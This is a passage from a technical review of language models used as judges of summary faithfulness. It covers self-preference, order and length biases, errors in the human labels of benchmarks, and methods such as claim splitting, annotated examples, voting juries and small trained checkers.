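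This result is weaker than it looks. All six averages were between 3.75 and 4, so they differed by less than a quarter of a point. The annotators had also barely agreed on which summary they preferred, so other annotators would have put many of the pairs where "people preferred the human summary" in a different group. If the GPT-3.5 summaries were slightly better on average, an unbiased judge could produce the same pattern. GPT-4 also did not write the summaries, so the experiment tests its preference for a related model's text, not its own.

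Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied self-preference more directly, using news summaries. They found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and other models better than chance, and tended to favour its own. To test whether recognition causes the preference, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognised their own text. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them.

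In this design, the judge changes while the summaries stay the same, so a change in preference cannot come from a change in quality. Fine-tuning could still have altered the judges in other ways, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, and the link between recognition and preference held in these checks. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, so the evidence that recognition causes its preference is indirect. Familiarity could also contribute to both recognition and preference, because a model may identify its own text by how predictable it is.

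### Judges that preferred human summaries

More recent judges do not always favour machine-written text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources included Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles and European laws. The same five models then rated every summary of 11,499 sources from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked the six summaries of each source.

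To reduce bias, the team hid the writers' names, shuffled the order of the summaries and excluded each model's vote on its own summaries. The model judges ranked the human summary above a given model's summary in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Human annotators, who saw a smaller sample, did so in 66% to 90%. Both groups rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, so any general preference for machine-written text was too weak to reverse the result.

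Self-preference persisted, however. The team repeated the calculation with each model's own vote included. The table shows how far the human summaries led each model's summaries on faithfulness, with and without that vote. The last column shows how far the model's own vote differed from the average of the other four. It is five times the change between the other two columns, because the own vote is one of five in the new average.

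| Summaries by | Human lead, own vote excluded | Human lead, own vote included | Extra generosity of own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Self-preference was largest on faithfulness, where a model's vote on its own writing was on average about 0.7 points more favourable than the votes of the other four models. The difference was about 0.4 points for coherence and conciseness and 0.3 for informativeness. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that self-preference is most visible on coherence and conciseness, because those are the only criteria on which including a model's own vote put it ahead of the human writers. But the human writers' leads on those two criteria were already close to zero, so a small bias could reverse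 them.

A judge that gives every model high scores might seem to favour itself in this table. Averaging over the five judges removes this effect, because those high scores raise the judge's own figure and lower the others'. Each model's summaries may also have real merits that only that model detects, but it would be a strange coincidence if this were true of all five.

Ignoring a model's vote on its own summaries is therefore a sensible precaution, but it requires a panel of judges. A developer who uses only GPT-4o to compare GPT-4o with a rival would have no votes left.

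The human summaries were publicly available, so the model judges may have seen them in training and favored them because they were familiar. This cannot explain why people also preferred them. When the team commissioned 120 new human summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared summaries of scientific papers for general readers, written by people, by GPT-4o (snapshot not named) and by versions of the small model Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned for the task. As a judge, GPT-4o scored the human summaries highest, followed by those of the fine-tuned models and then its own. Human raters, who assessed summaries of 15 papers, also ranked GPT-4o last among the models.

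If GPT-4o favored its own summaries here, the bias was too weak to reverse a clear difference in quality. A smaller bias is still possible, because its summaries could finish last even if they deserved an average of 3.0 and it gave them 3.4. Such a bias would matter more when comparing two systems of similar quality.

### Order and length

The order in which a judge reads summaries can affect its choice. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues shuffled the order, which prevents one system from always benefiting but does not make any single verdict more reliable. With shuffling, a judge that always chose the first summary would give two systems about half the wins each, making them look closely matched. Shen and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which exposes the problem because such a judge would choose a different system when the order was reversed. The developer can then count contradictory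 pairs of verdicts as ties.

Length is harder to deal with, since a longer summary may really cover more. On InstruSum, the original GPT-4 favoured longer summaries more than people did. This kind of preference could also have influenced GPT-4o's verdict on its own summaries of scientific papers. On SciNews, the largest of the three datasets in that study, the average lengths were:

| Summaries by | Average length in tokens |
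|---|---|
| People | 695 |
| Best fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 692 |
| GPT-4o | 611 |

GPT-4o's scores put these three in the same order, and the human raters agreed. Quality may fully explain the order, but a preference for length could have offset some self-preference.

The human summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, so a preference for longer text cannot explain why the judges ranked the human summaries first.

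## Re-examination of the human labels

Agreement with human labels measures a judge's accuracy only if the labels are correct. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that repeats the annotators' mistakes scores 100%. Several teams have therefore rechecked the labels, usually those that a language model disagreed with.

Researchers who re-examined the human labels found that annotators had passed some summaries that contain errors and rejected some that do not. On news summaries, corrected labels usually raise the judges' scores, although the way researchers make the corrections exaggerates the gain. On short stories, better labels lowered GPT-4's score.

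### Turning ratings into yes/no labels

Some human labels changed meaning before they were used to test any judge. SummEval's experts rated consistency from 1 to 5, but balanced accuracy needs two classes, so the ratings had to be split at a cut-off. *TRUE* (2022), which puts 11 datasets into a common yes/no format, counts a SummEval summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 is therefore labelled unfaithful, as is one rated 1 by all three.

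Under this rule, 81.6% of the 1,600 summaries in *TRUE* are faithful. *SummaC* (2021) states the same rule but reports 90.6% for its 1,700 summaries. The extra 100 summaries cannot explain the difference, because *SummaC* has about 1,540 faithful summaries and *TRUE* has about 1,306. Some summaries probably have opposite labels in the two benchmarks.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose three annotators read a three-sentence summary from FRANK and each objects to a different sentence. *TRUE* takes a majority vote on each sentence and requires every sentence to pass, so it labels this summary faithful. *SummaC* labels the same summary unfaithful because it requires most annotators to have found no errors.

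The cut-off matters most for summaries with middling ratings, where it largely determines whether GPT-4's verdicts count as right or wrong. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4 (snapshot not named) on DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries that three annotators had rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4 passed 2% of the summaries with an average rating of about 1.5, 46% of those rated about 3.5, and 88% of those rated about 5. Laban and colleagues argue that annotators should look for errors instead of rating faithfulness on a scale, because nobody can say exactly how a 3 differs from a 4.

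### Averaging bias

Under the usual definition, a summary is unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported sentence. *Averaging Bias* tests whether human labels follow that rule. For example, this is a summary of the Tarnley Bridge item: "Tarnley Bridge has closed. Engineers found cracks in its supports. Repairs will take six months." The first two sentences are faithful and score 1 each, but the third is false and scores 0. The summary fails under the strict rule, which takes the lowest score. However, the average score is 0.67, and a reader with a good general impression of the summary might pass it.

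The researchers had five open-weight judges label every sentence in four benchmarks. They then calculated how strongly the human label for each summary correlated (Pearson) with its lowest sentence score and with its average sentence score. If people applied the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the lowest score would have a correlation of 1. The average would have a slightly lower correlation, for example 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being faithful.

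In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation for the strict rule and the second is the correlation for the average.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
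| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The average matched the labels better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

The team also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence as false. A team member then checked the sentences that all five had flagged, in up to 25 summaries per benchmark.

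| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a flag from all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One SummEval summary said Barcelona were six points clear in the league, but the article said they were six games from the title. Other confirmed errors are less serious. Several are text left over from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which the source does not support but which would not mislead readers.

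Mistakes like these can lower a strict judge's score when the judge is right and the annotators are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 summaries are faithful and 40 are not, and the annotators wrongly label 10 of the 40 as faithful. The benchmark then has 70 "faithful" labels and 30 "unfaithful" ones. A perfect judge flags all 40 unfaithful summaries, so its measured specificity is 60/70, or 86%, and its balanced accuracy is 93%. A lenient judge that misses only those 10 summaries scores 100%, so a developer who chooses by score will pick the less accurate judge.

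### How strong the evidence for averaging is

The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least suitable for the question. HaluEval treats the reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail as faithful and uses false versions written by ChatGPT. Nobody rated the summaries, so the labels cannot show how people judge. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and automatic sentence splitting left many fragments. The annotator could not give a clear label to 54% of the sampled sentences. For two of the judges, the rule that best matched the human labels in AggreFact-Other was to pass a text if any one of its sentences is faithful, which no sensible annotator would do.

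On the remaining two datasets, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the judges split three to two and most of the gaps are small. Small gaps do not rule out a large bias, because in the team's simulation for AggreFact-CNN, the average led by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

A judge's own mistakes can also produce the pattern. With three sentences, one false alarm reduces the lowest score from 1 to 0 but the average by only a third. The researchers calculated that on AggreFact-CNN the test is valid only if a judge mislabels fewer than 17.5% of sentences. They estimated error rates of 12% to 16% for the five judges, but from only 82 sentences. The upper bounds of all five confidence intervals, 22% to 26%, exceed the limit.

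Even where the pattern is real, annotators may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them. A reader who applies the strict rule but overlooks each false sentence half the time will pass half of the summaries with one false sentence, a quarter of those with two and an eighth of those with three. Her labels will follow the share of faithful sentences even though she never averages anything. Missing errors and forgiving them have the same effect on the scores when comparing judges, but a benchmark designer would need to fix them differently. Clearer instructions would help readers who forgive errors, while sentence-by-sentence checking would help those who overlook them.

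Checking by sentence does not completely remove the problem. The researchers repeated the test on sentences from TofuEval and MSumBench that people had labelled one at a time. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims. The average again matched the human labels better, for every judge on both datasets. In one case, a sentence said that a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". However, a person checked ten sentences from each dataset in which all five judges had rejected a claim, and found real errors in only four from one dataset and five from the other. The judges' false alarms may therefore explain much of this result.

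### Disputes between GPT-4 and the labels

Laban and colleagues had already read GPT-4's explanations and found errors that AggreFact's labels missed. GPT-4 had rejected 101 summaries that the benchmark labels faithful. An annotator judged that 80 of its explanations identified a real error, at least in part, although some of the 80 also contained mistakes. The team concluded that at least 6% of the labels it had tested were wrong.

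The team did not review the summaries that GPT-4 passed and the annotators rejected, so this check could only find errors that the annotators had missed. The 6% is therefore a minimum, and it does not show how often the annotators were too strict.

### When two models oppose the label

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed disagreements in both directions. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the 1,600 SummEval summaries and the 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries in QAGS, using the labels from *TRUE*. Each model had to give a reason and copy the first unsupported words, or write "none". Both models ran with reasoning off or at the lowest setting.

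Two of the researchers then settled cases in which the models and the label did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Both models disagreed with the label in 21 of the QAGS cases and 63 of the SummEval cases. The table shows how often the two researchers sided with the models.

| | QAGS | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Models found an error, label said faithful | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
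| Models found no error, label said unfaithful | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Total | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

The second row shows that the benchmark labels were also often too strict. In SummEval, the conversion rule may partly explain this, since a single expert's score of 4 is enough for a summary to be labeled unfaithful.

Agreement between the two models made a large difference. When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the model in just 1 of 12 QAGS cases and 3 of 10 SummEval cases. In most of these cases, GPT-5 Mini had passed a summary that both Gemini and the human annotators had rejected. When only Gemini disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with Gemini in about three-quarters of cases.

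With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's plain accuracy on QAGS rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval, GPT-5 Mini's estimated gain was from 88.7% to 91.0% and Gemini's from 86.9% to 90.7%. The SummEval estimates assume that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100, which is risky because the researchers did not choose those 100 at random.

### What the adjudicators saw

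The adjudicators read the original label and both models' reasons before deciding. A good explanation can help a reader notice a real error, but it can also persuade them that a harmless phrase is wrong.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect can be large. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelling the topics of transcripts agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators working on subjective labelling tasks readily adopted a model's suggestions, and testing models against the resulting labels raised the measured F1 for some labels by as much as 0.56. Deciding whether a summary is faithful is usually less subjective, so the effect may be smaller.

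In a study by Subbiah and colleagues, freelancers who had read GPT-4's suggested errors before judging story summaries rejected about 15 of the 36 summaries that the final labels count as faithful. GPT-4 flagged one summary for calling a character the victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The freelancers accepted this as an error, although the character says in the story that she was cursed.

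Atasoy and colleagues' tie-breaking rule also favoured the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the case. When both models opposed the original label, their side therefore always won by three votes to two. The adjudicators had initially disagreed on 5 of the 41 QAGS cases and 17 of the 100 SummEval cases, so the rule can have decided only a minority of cases.

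### A review with hidden labels

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers re-examined cases where the models disagreed with the original human label. They saw neither the label nor the models' verdict, so neither could influence their judgment. The cases came from a sample that included 160 of the XSum summaries Maynez and colleagues had labelled. The combined verdict of four models, including GPT-4, differed from the original label on 39.4% of these summaries. The researchers found the label wrong on 16.9% of all 160, so they sided with the models in about 43% of the disagreements.

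This is much lower than the 71% and 87% in the later study. Hiding the labels may be one reason, but the four models were also older, two of them were small, and XSum summaries are harder to label. Even so, a blind review confirmed that the labels contain many errors.

Some of those errors must have come from labeling too strictly. Only 10.6% of the summaries were originally labeled "faithful", so even if all of these labels were wrong, they could not account for all the corrections. At least 6.3% of the summaries must have changed from unfaithful to faithful.

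Across the XSum summaries and three datasets of other kinds of text, GPT-4 (snapshot not named) was 83% accurate against the corrected labels, up from 73% against the original ones. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine, probably because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

### Errors that nobody disputes

All of these studies reviewed only the summaries on which the judge and the human label disagreed, which makes the corrected scores too high. Suppose the two agree on 80 of 100 summaries but are both wrong on 8 of those, and the label is wrong on 10 of the 20 where they disagree. The judge's measured accuracy is 80%, and correcting the 10 wrong labels raises it to 90%. That figure still counts the 8 shared mistakes as correct, because nobody reviewed them. The judge was actually right on 72 + 10 summaries, or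 82%, so 8 of the 10 points of apparent improvement are false.

Such mistakes are likely to be common in summaries, because people and models both tend to overlook small changes of meaning in fluent text. A random sample of the undisputed cases would show how common they are, but neither Atasoy and colleagues nor Nahum and colleagues took one.

Subbiah and colleagues' original labels for the short-story summaries came from three freelancers, who agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.85) and passed 63.5% of the summaries. After a closer check of every summary, only 37.5% passed under the labels merged from all three groups of readers. GPT-4's balanced accuracy with the verdict-only prompt fell from 63.0% against the original labels to 57.8% against the merged ones, because it had also missed many of the newly found errors.

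The original labels also hid the gap between GPT-4 and careful readers. Against those labels, the researchers' own verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, barely above the 67.1% for GPT-4 checking claim by claim. Against the merged labels, the researchers scored 85.8% and GPT-4 scored 65.3%. The second comparison favours the researchers, because the merged labels include every error they found.

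### Agreement and ambiguity

High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, two annotators who agreed on a yes/no question would have been right about 92% of the time. The task had four labels, so two annotators were even less likely to pick the same wrong one by chance. Some of their mistakes must have had a common cause, such as a misleading sentence in the source.

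The labels also depend on who the annotators are. When Subbiah and colleagues asked for a simple verdict on each story summary, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers passed 97%, Upwork freelancers passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%. A judge that approves nearly everything would score very well against the Mechanical Turk labels.

Low agreement can mean that the annotators were careless or that the question has no clear answer. Even the experts who labelled FaithBench sometimes agreed no better than chance before they discussed their verdicts. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate the two causes. They took 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and had four models, including GPT-4o, check them. Three further model checks removed cases in which the reasoning looked poor. Two researchers then read each of the remaining 344 disputes:

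| Outcome | Disputes | Share of all 1,749 claims |
|---|---|---|
| The label was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

One ambiguous claim from AggreFact referred to "the Red Devils", while the article said "United". Readers who know that both names refer to Manchester United will accept the claim, but others may reject it, and calling either judgment wrong would be arbitrary.

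On the CNN/DailyMail part of AggreFact, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, while those labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. The original annotators had mostly been too strict, which is the opposite of what averaging bias predicts. Both results can be true because one study searched for errors in summaries that had passed, and the other checked single claims. The researchers also read the models' reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more willing to accept a claim.

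After the corrections, the small specialised checker MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models. The ranking excludes GPT-4o and the other three models that had found the disputes, because the new labels might favour them. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data first.

### Reading older GPT-4 scores

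GPT-4's false-alarm rate on older news benchmarks is the most doubtful figure. A high rate may mean that GPT-4 invented errors or that it found errors the annotators missed, and only checking the individual cases can show which. Small differences between judges on these benchmarks are also unreliable. For example, Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy on AggreFact of 73.6% for GPT-4 and 76.0% for DAE, an older checker. At least 6% of the labels are wrong, so the 2.4-point gap does not show which is better.

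The corrections for newer models cannot simply be added to GPT-4's scores, because GPT-5 Mini may have been right in disputes where GPT-4 would have been wrong.

Label errors are a much less plausible explanation for the errors that GPT-4 models missed on FaithBench. By the estimate given earlier, GPT-4o flagged about 115 of the 396 summaries in which most annotators had marked a clear error. Even if all of those flags were correct, its true sensitivity could be 85% only if no more than about 135 of the 396 summaries were really unfaithful. The annotators would then have been wrong about the other 261, or two-thirds of the total, even though they had discussed the summaries and marked the exact words at fault.

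The experiments with planted errors and the tests of whether a judge repeats its verdicts are also safer, because neither depends on these labels.

These re-examinations all concern faithfulness, so they do not show how reliable the human labels for coverage are.

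## Comparisons of ways to improve the judge

Most proposals for improving faithfulness judging change how much the judge checks at a time, which examples it is given, how many judges there are, or which model is used. GPT-4o judges much better when given annotated errors in other summaries of the same article, but few users have such annotations. Having it check a long text sentence by sentence also helps a great deal and needs no annotations. Small trained checkers come close to GPT-4o and cost far less, and one matches GPT-5.2.

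### Splitting the summary into claims

To check a summary claim by claim, a language model rewrites each sentence as short claims. The judge then compares each claim with the source, and a program combines the verdicts, usually by rejecting the summary if any claim fails.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give an example from a broadcast interview. According to one summary sentence, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, because the airlines and the experts each take a position on both problems. In the interview, the expert accepts the weather as an excuse and blames the airlines only for the labour problems. The claim that experts disagree about the weather therefore has no support in the interview, and this is easier to notice when the claim stands alone.

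In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, splitting summaries into claims seemed to make GPT-4o less accurate. Its balanced accuracy averaged 73.0% claim by claim and 76.6% or 77.4% on whole summaries, depending on the prompt. But the claim-by-claim test also had its own prompt, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the claims, so any mistakes in its rewriting counted against GPT-4o. With the prompt that scored 76.6%, the judge sees the whole summary but has to label each sentence and copy out the evidence, which is also a kind of splitting.

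That prompt comes from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o (snapshot not named) with several prompts on about 400 responses to requests about a document, including some requests for summaries. The table converts the paper's error rates into the terms used here.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Unfaithful responses flagged | Faithful responses passed | Balanced accuracy |
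|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then give one verdict on the whole response | 6% | 99% | 53% |
| Label each sentence | 47% | 88% | 68% |
| Label each sentence, very strictly | 68% | 83% | 75% |
| Label each sentence, then double-check | 82% | 61% | 72% |

The first column of figures is uncertain by roughly ten points because only about 60 of the responses were unfaithful, but the gap between 6% and 47% is far too large to be due to chance. When GPT-4o gave a single verdict on each long response, it passed nearly all of them, much as it did on FaithBench.

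Splitting sentences further, into separate facts, improves the judge very little. Tang, Laban and Durrett gave GPT-4 (snapshot not named) about 13,000 claims, mostly single sentences, from ten datasets. They then split each claim into its separate facts, typically two to four, and reran the judge. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost rose from $107 to $212. Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with five newer OpenAI models. Macro-F1 rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points for four of them, including GPT-4o, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.2. Most of the benefit of splitting summaries therefore seems to come from judging every sentence.

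Some weaker checkers gain more from splitting. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of the larger AlignScore model from 58.3% to 65.2%. These checkers take no instructions, so the prompt cannot explain the difference.

Splitting can also introduce errors. As with the short stories, checking more claims gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag a supported one. A claim may also lose context it needs. If a summary of the Tarnley Bridge item says "It will take eight months", the judge needs the context that "it" means the repairs. Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to make sense alone, but its accuracy as a judge stayed at 75.3%. Splitting can also hide real errors. "Tarnley Bridge closed because buses had moved to Mill Road" is false, but a careless split drops the false "because" and leaves two supported claims, one about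 the closure and one about the buses.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues' proposed method, FaithJudge, shows the judge other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. The annotations mark the words at fault, point to the relevant part of the source and label each error as unwanted, benign or questionable. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the team could show the judge nine annotated summaries and ask about the tenth. The table compares FaithJudge with each model's best result without examples on the same benchmark.

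| Judge | Best prompt without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |

With FaithJudge, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Given more annotated summaries, it found more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that did not benefit.

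The gain probably comes from different summarisers making the same mistakes. If three of them attribute a song to the wrong album, a judge given the annotations can look for that mistake in the next summary. Some of the gain may also come from the judge copying the annotators' own mistakes.

The gain was smaller on RAGTruth summaries, where o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% with the FACTS Grounding prompt to 84.9% with FaithJudge. RAGTruth supplies only five other summaries per article, and its errors are easier to find without help.

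To judge a summary, FaithJudge needs human-annotated summaries of the same article. A developer who wants to check a summary of this morning's meeting won't have these. The method suits a fixed benchmark, where people annotate the first ten models' summaries and FaithJudge can then assess each new model. Tamber and colleagues use it for such a leaderboard. When they ranked the ten FaithBench models by all types of error, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human annotations. Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses a small trained checker, ordered 16 differently.

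An earlier method, *ALLURE* (Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), avoids that restriction by using examples from other articles. It compares GPT-4's verdicts with known answers and adds the corrected mistakes to the prompt as examples after a person has checked them. In one experiment, GPT-4 (snapshot not named) judged whether SummEval summaries by four systems were factually correct. Summaries with a human consistency score below 2.5 counted as incorrect. With four or more examples, GPT-4's accuracy improved for all four systems.

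This is weaker evidence than the FaithBench results because the team reports only plain accuracy. Most SummEval summaries are consistent, so GPT-4 could have gained accuracy just by labeling more of them consistent. Each example includes its source text, so a prompt with four examples costs about five times as much as one with none.

The choice of examples seems to matter more than the number. In a second experiment, GPT-4 marked 504 answers to planning puzzles, and its performance fell as the number of examples grew to about 30, then improved at 45. It made 19 errors with the full set, 62 without the examples of answers that had misled it by repeating words from the question, and 23 without the examples of long, rambling answers.

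### Voting

Several judges can vote on each summary. Tamber and colleagues tried this on FaithBench with GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, all using FaithJudge. The majority vote scored 80.7%, slightly more than GPT-4o alone but less than o3-mini's 84.0%. Adding o3-mini as a fourth judge, with ties counted as unfaithful, lowered the score to 80.2%.

A majority vote among several judges can be less accurate than the best judge alone, because the weaker judges can outvote it. If three judges are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 87% of the time.

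Shared errors limit the benefit of voting, even when the judges are equally accurate. Suppose three judges are each right about 80 of 100 summaries. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90. If all three are wrong about the same 10 summaries and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 87, and adding more judges that share those 10 errors cannot raise the total above 90. Shared errors are likely because models learn from similar text and tend to overlook the same subtle changes of meaning.

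Voting helped when the judges were similarly good. On RAGTruth summaries, the balanced accuracy with FaithJudge was 84.9% for o3-mini, 82.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 83.7% for Llama 4 Maverick, while their majority vote reached 88.0%. On FaithBench, the same panel reached 79.1%, compared with 77.6% for its best member. These FaithBench figures are lower than those in the table because here every benign or questionable summary counted as unfaithful. The gain of 1.5 to 3 points is useful, but voting triples the number of model calls.

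In parts of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), one judge answers three times, and an error counts if any answer reports it. This rule finds more errors than majority voting but also raises more false alarms.

### Panels and weighted juries

To make a leaderboard fairer, Jacovi and colleagues have Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge every response. A model's factuality score is the average of the percentages of its responses that each judge passes. They found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. If one judge in three is too generous by that much, the average rises by only about 1%.

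Averaging does not make the percentage dependable, because the judges differ greatly in strictness and a different panel would have produced a different score. On the public half of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of the responses by OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o passed 50.1% of them. The judges also check whether each response addresses the request. If all three find that it does not, the response counts as inaccurate, which stops a model from scoring well with vague answers that contain nothing to check.

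A more elaborate approach is to choose a new jury for each text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a separate statistical model for each of ten judges to predict when its score would be close to a human expert's. The predictions depend on features such as the text's length, readability and topic, and how much the summary compresses the source. For each new text, the program picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. The ten judges include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but no GPT-4 model.

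This jury had the highest average correlation with human scores on all six tasks tested, three of which involved summaries. Its Kendall's tau was 0.68 for judging whether answers to questions stayed faithful to retrieved texts, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. The best single judge varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at judging whether summaries were faithful but one of the worst at judging whether they were complete.

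The method needs human scores for training, and what it learned transferred only partly to new subject areas. It also fails when all the available judges are unreliable. The jury did worse on long and complex answers, and even its top-ranked members had lower predicted reliability in the cases it got wrong.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) weights judges without human labels. It uses item response theory, as in the earlier tests of reworded prompts, but compares judges instead of prompts. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to α², where α here is how sharply the judge's scores rise with the estimated quality of the summaries. Other things being equal, a judge with twice the α counts about four times as much. The method also allows for judges that are consistently strict or lenient.

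Ahn tested a pool of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models on SummEval. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the dataset's four dimensions. Dawid–Skene, an older method, estimates a full confusion matrix for each judge.

| Method | All 1,600 summaries | Samples of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 |

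The plain average scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone (0.531), and AGORA scored higher. AGORA kept its advantage on small samples because it estimates only five numbers per judge on a five-point scale, while Dawid–Skene estimates 25. When Ahn combined 14 judges, the plain average reached 0.572 and AGORA 0.577, so weighting matters less in a large pool of similar judges.

Choosing a better judge can matter more than weighting several. Gemma-4-31B, which was not in the pool of five, reached 0.566 alone. With a pool of the five strongest judges instead, AGORA beat Gemma by 0.016 to 0.034 on SummEval, but Ahn needed human labels to identify those five. AGORA also learns each judge's weight from agreement between the judges. If four miss the same kind of error and the fifth finds it, AGORA will give the fifth less weight.

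### Small trained checkers

A small model trained only to check claims can be much cheaper than a general one. The difficulty is finding enough realistic errors to train it on. Tang, Laban and Durrett solved this for MiniCheck by having GPT-4 write documents in which each fact depends on two sentences:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when a reader combines them.
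3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes a second version without one of the sentences. This version no longer supports the claim, and a further check removes cases where it still does.

For example, "The repairs will end in November" follows from "Work starts in March" and "The work will take eight months" together, but not from either one alone. Matching words is not enough to distinguish the two versions of the document, so the checker has to learn to combine facts.

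The team's other procedure starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises each section in one sentence, the researchers delete sentences from the section one at a time, and GPT-4 decides which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from an existing dataset about whether one text follows from another.

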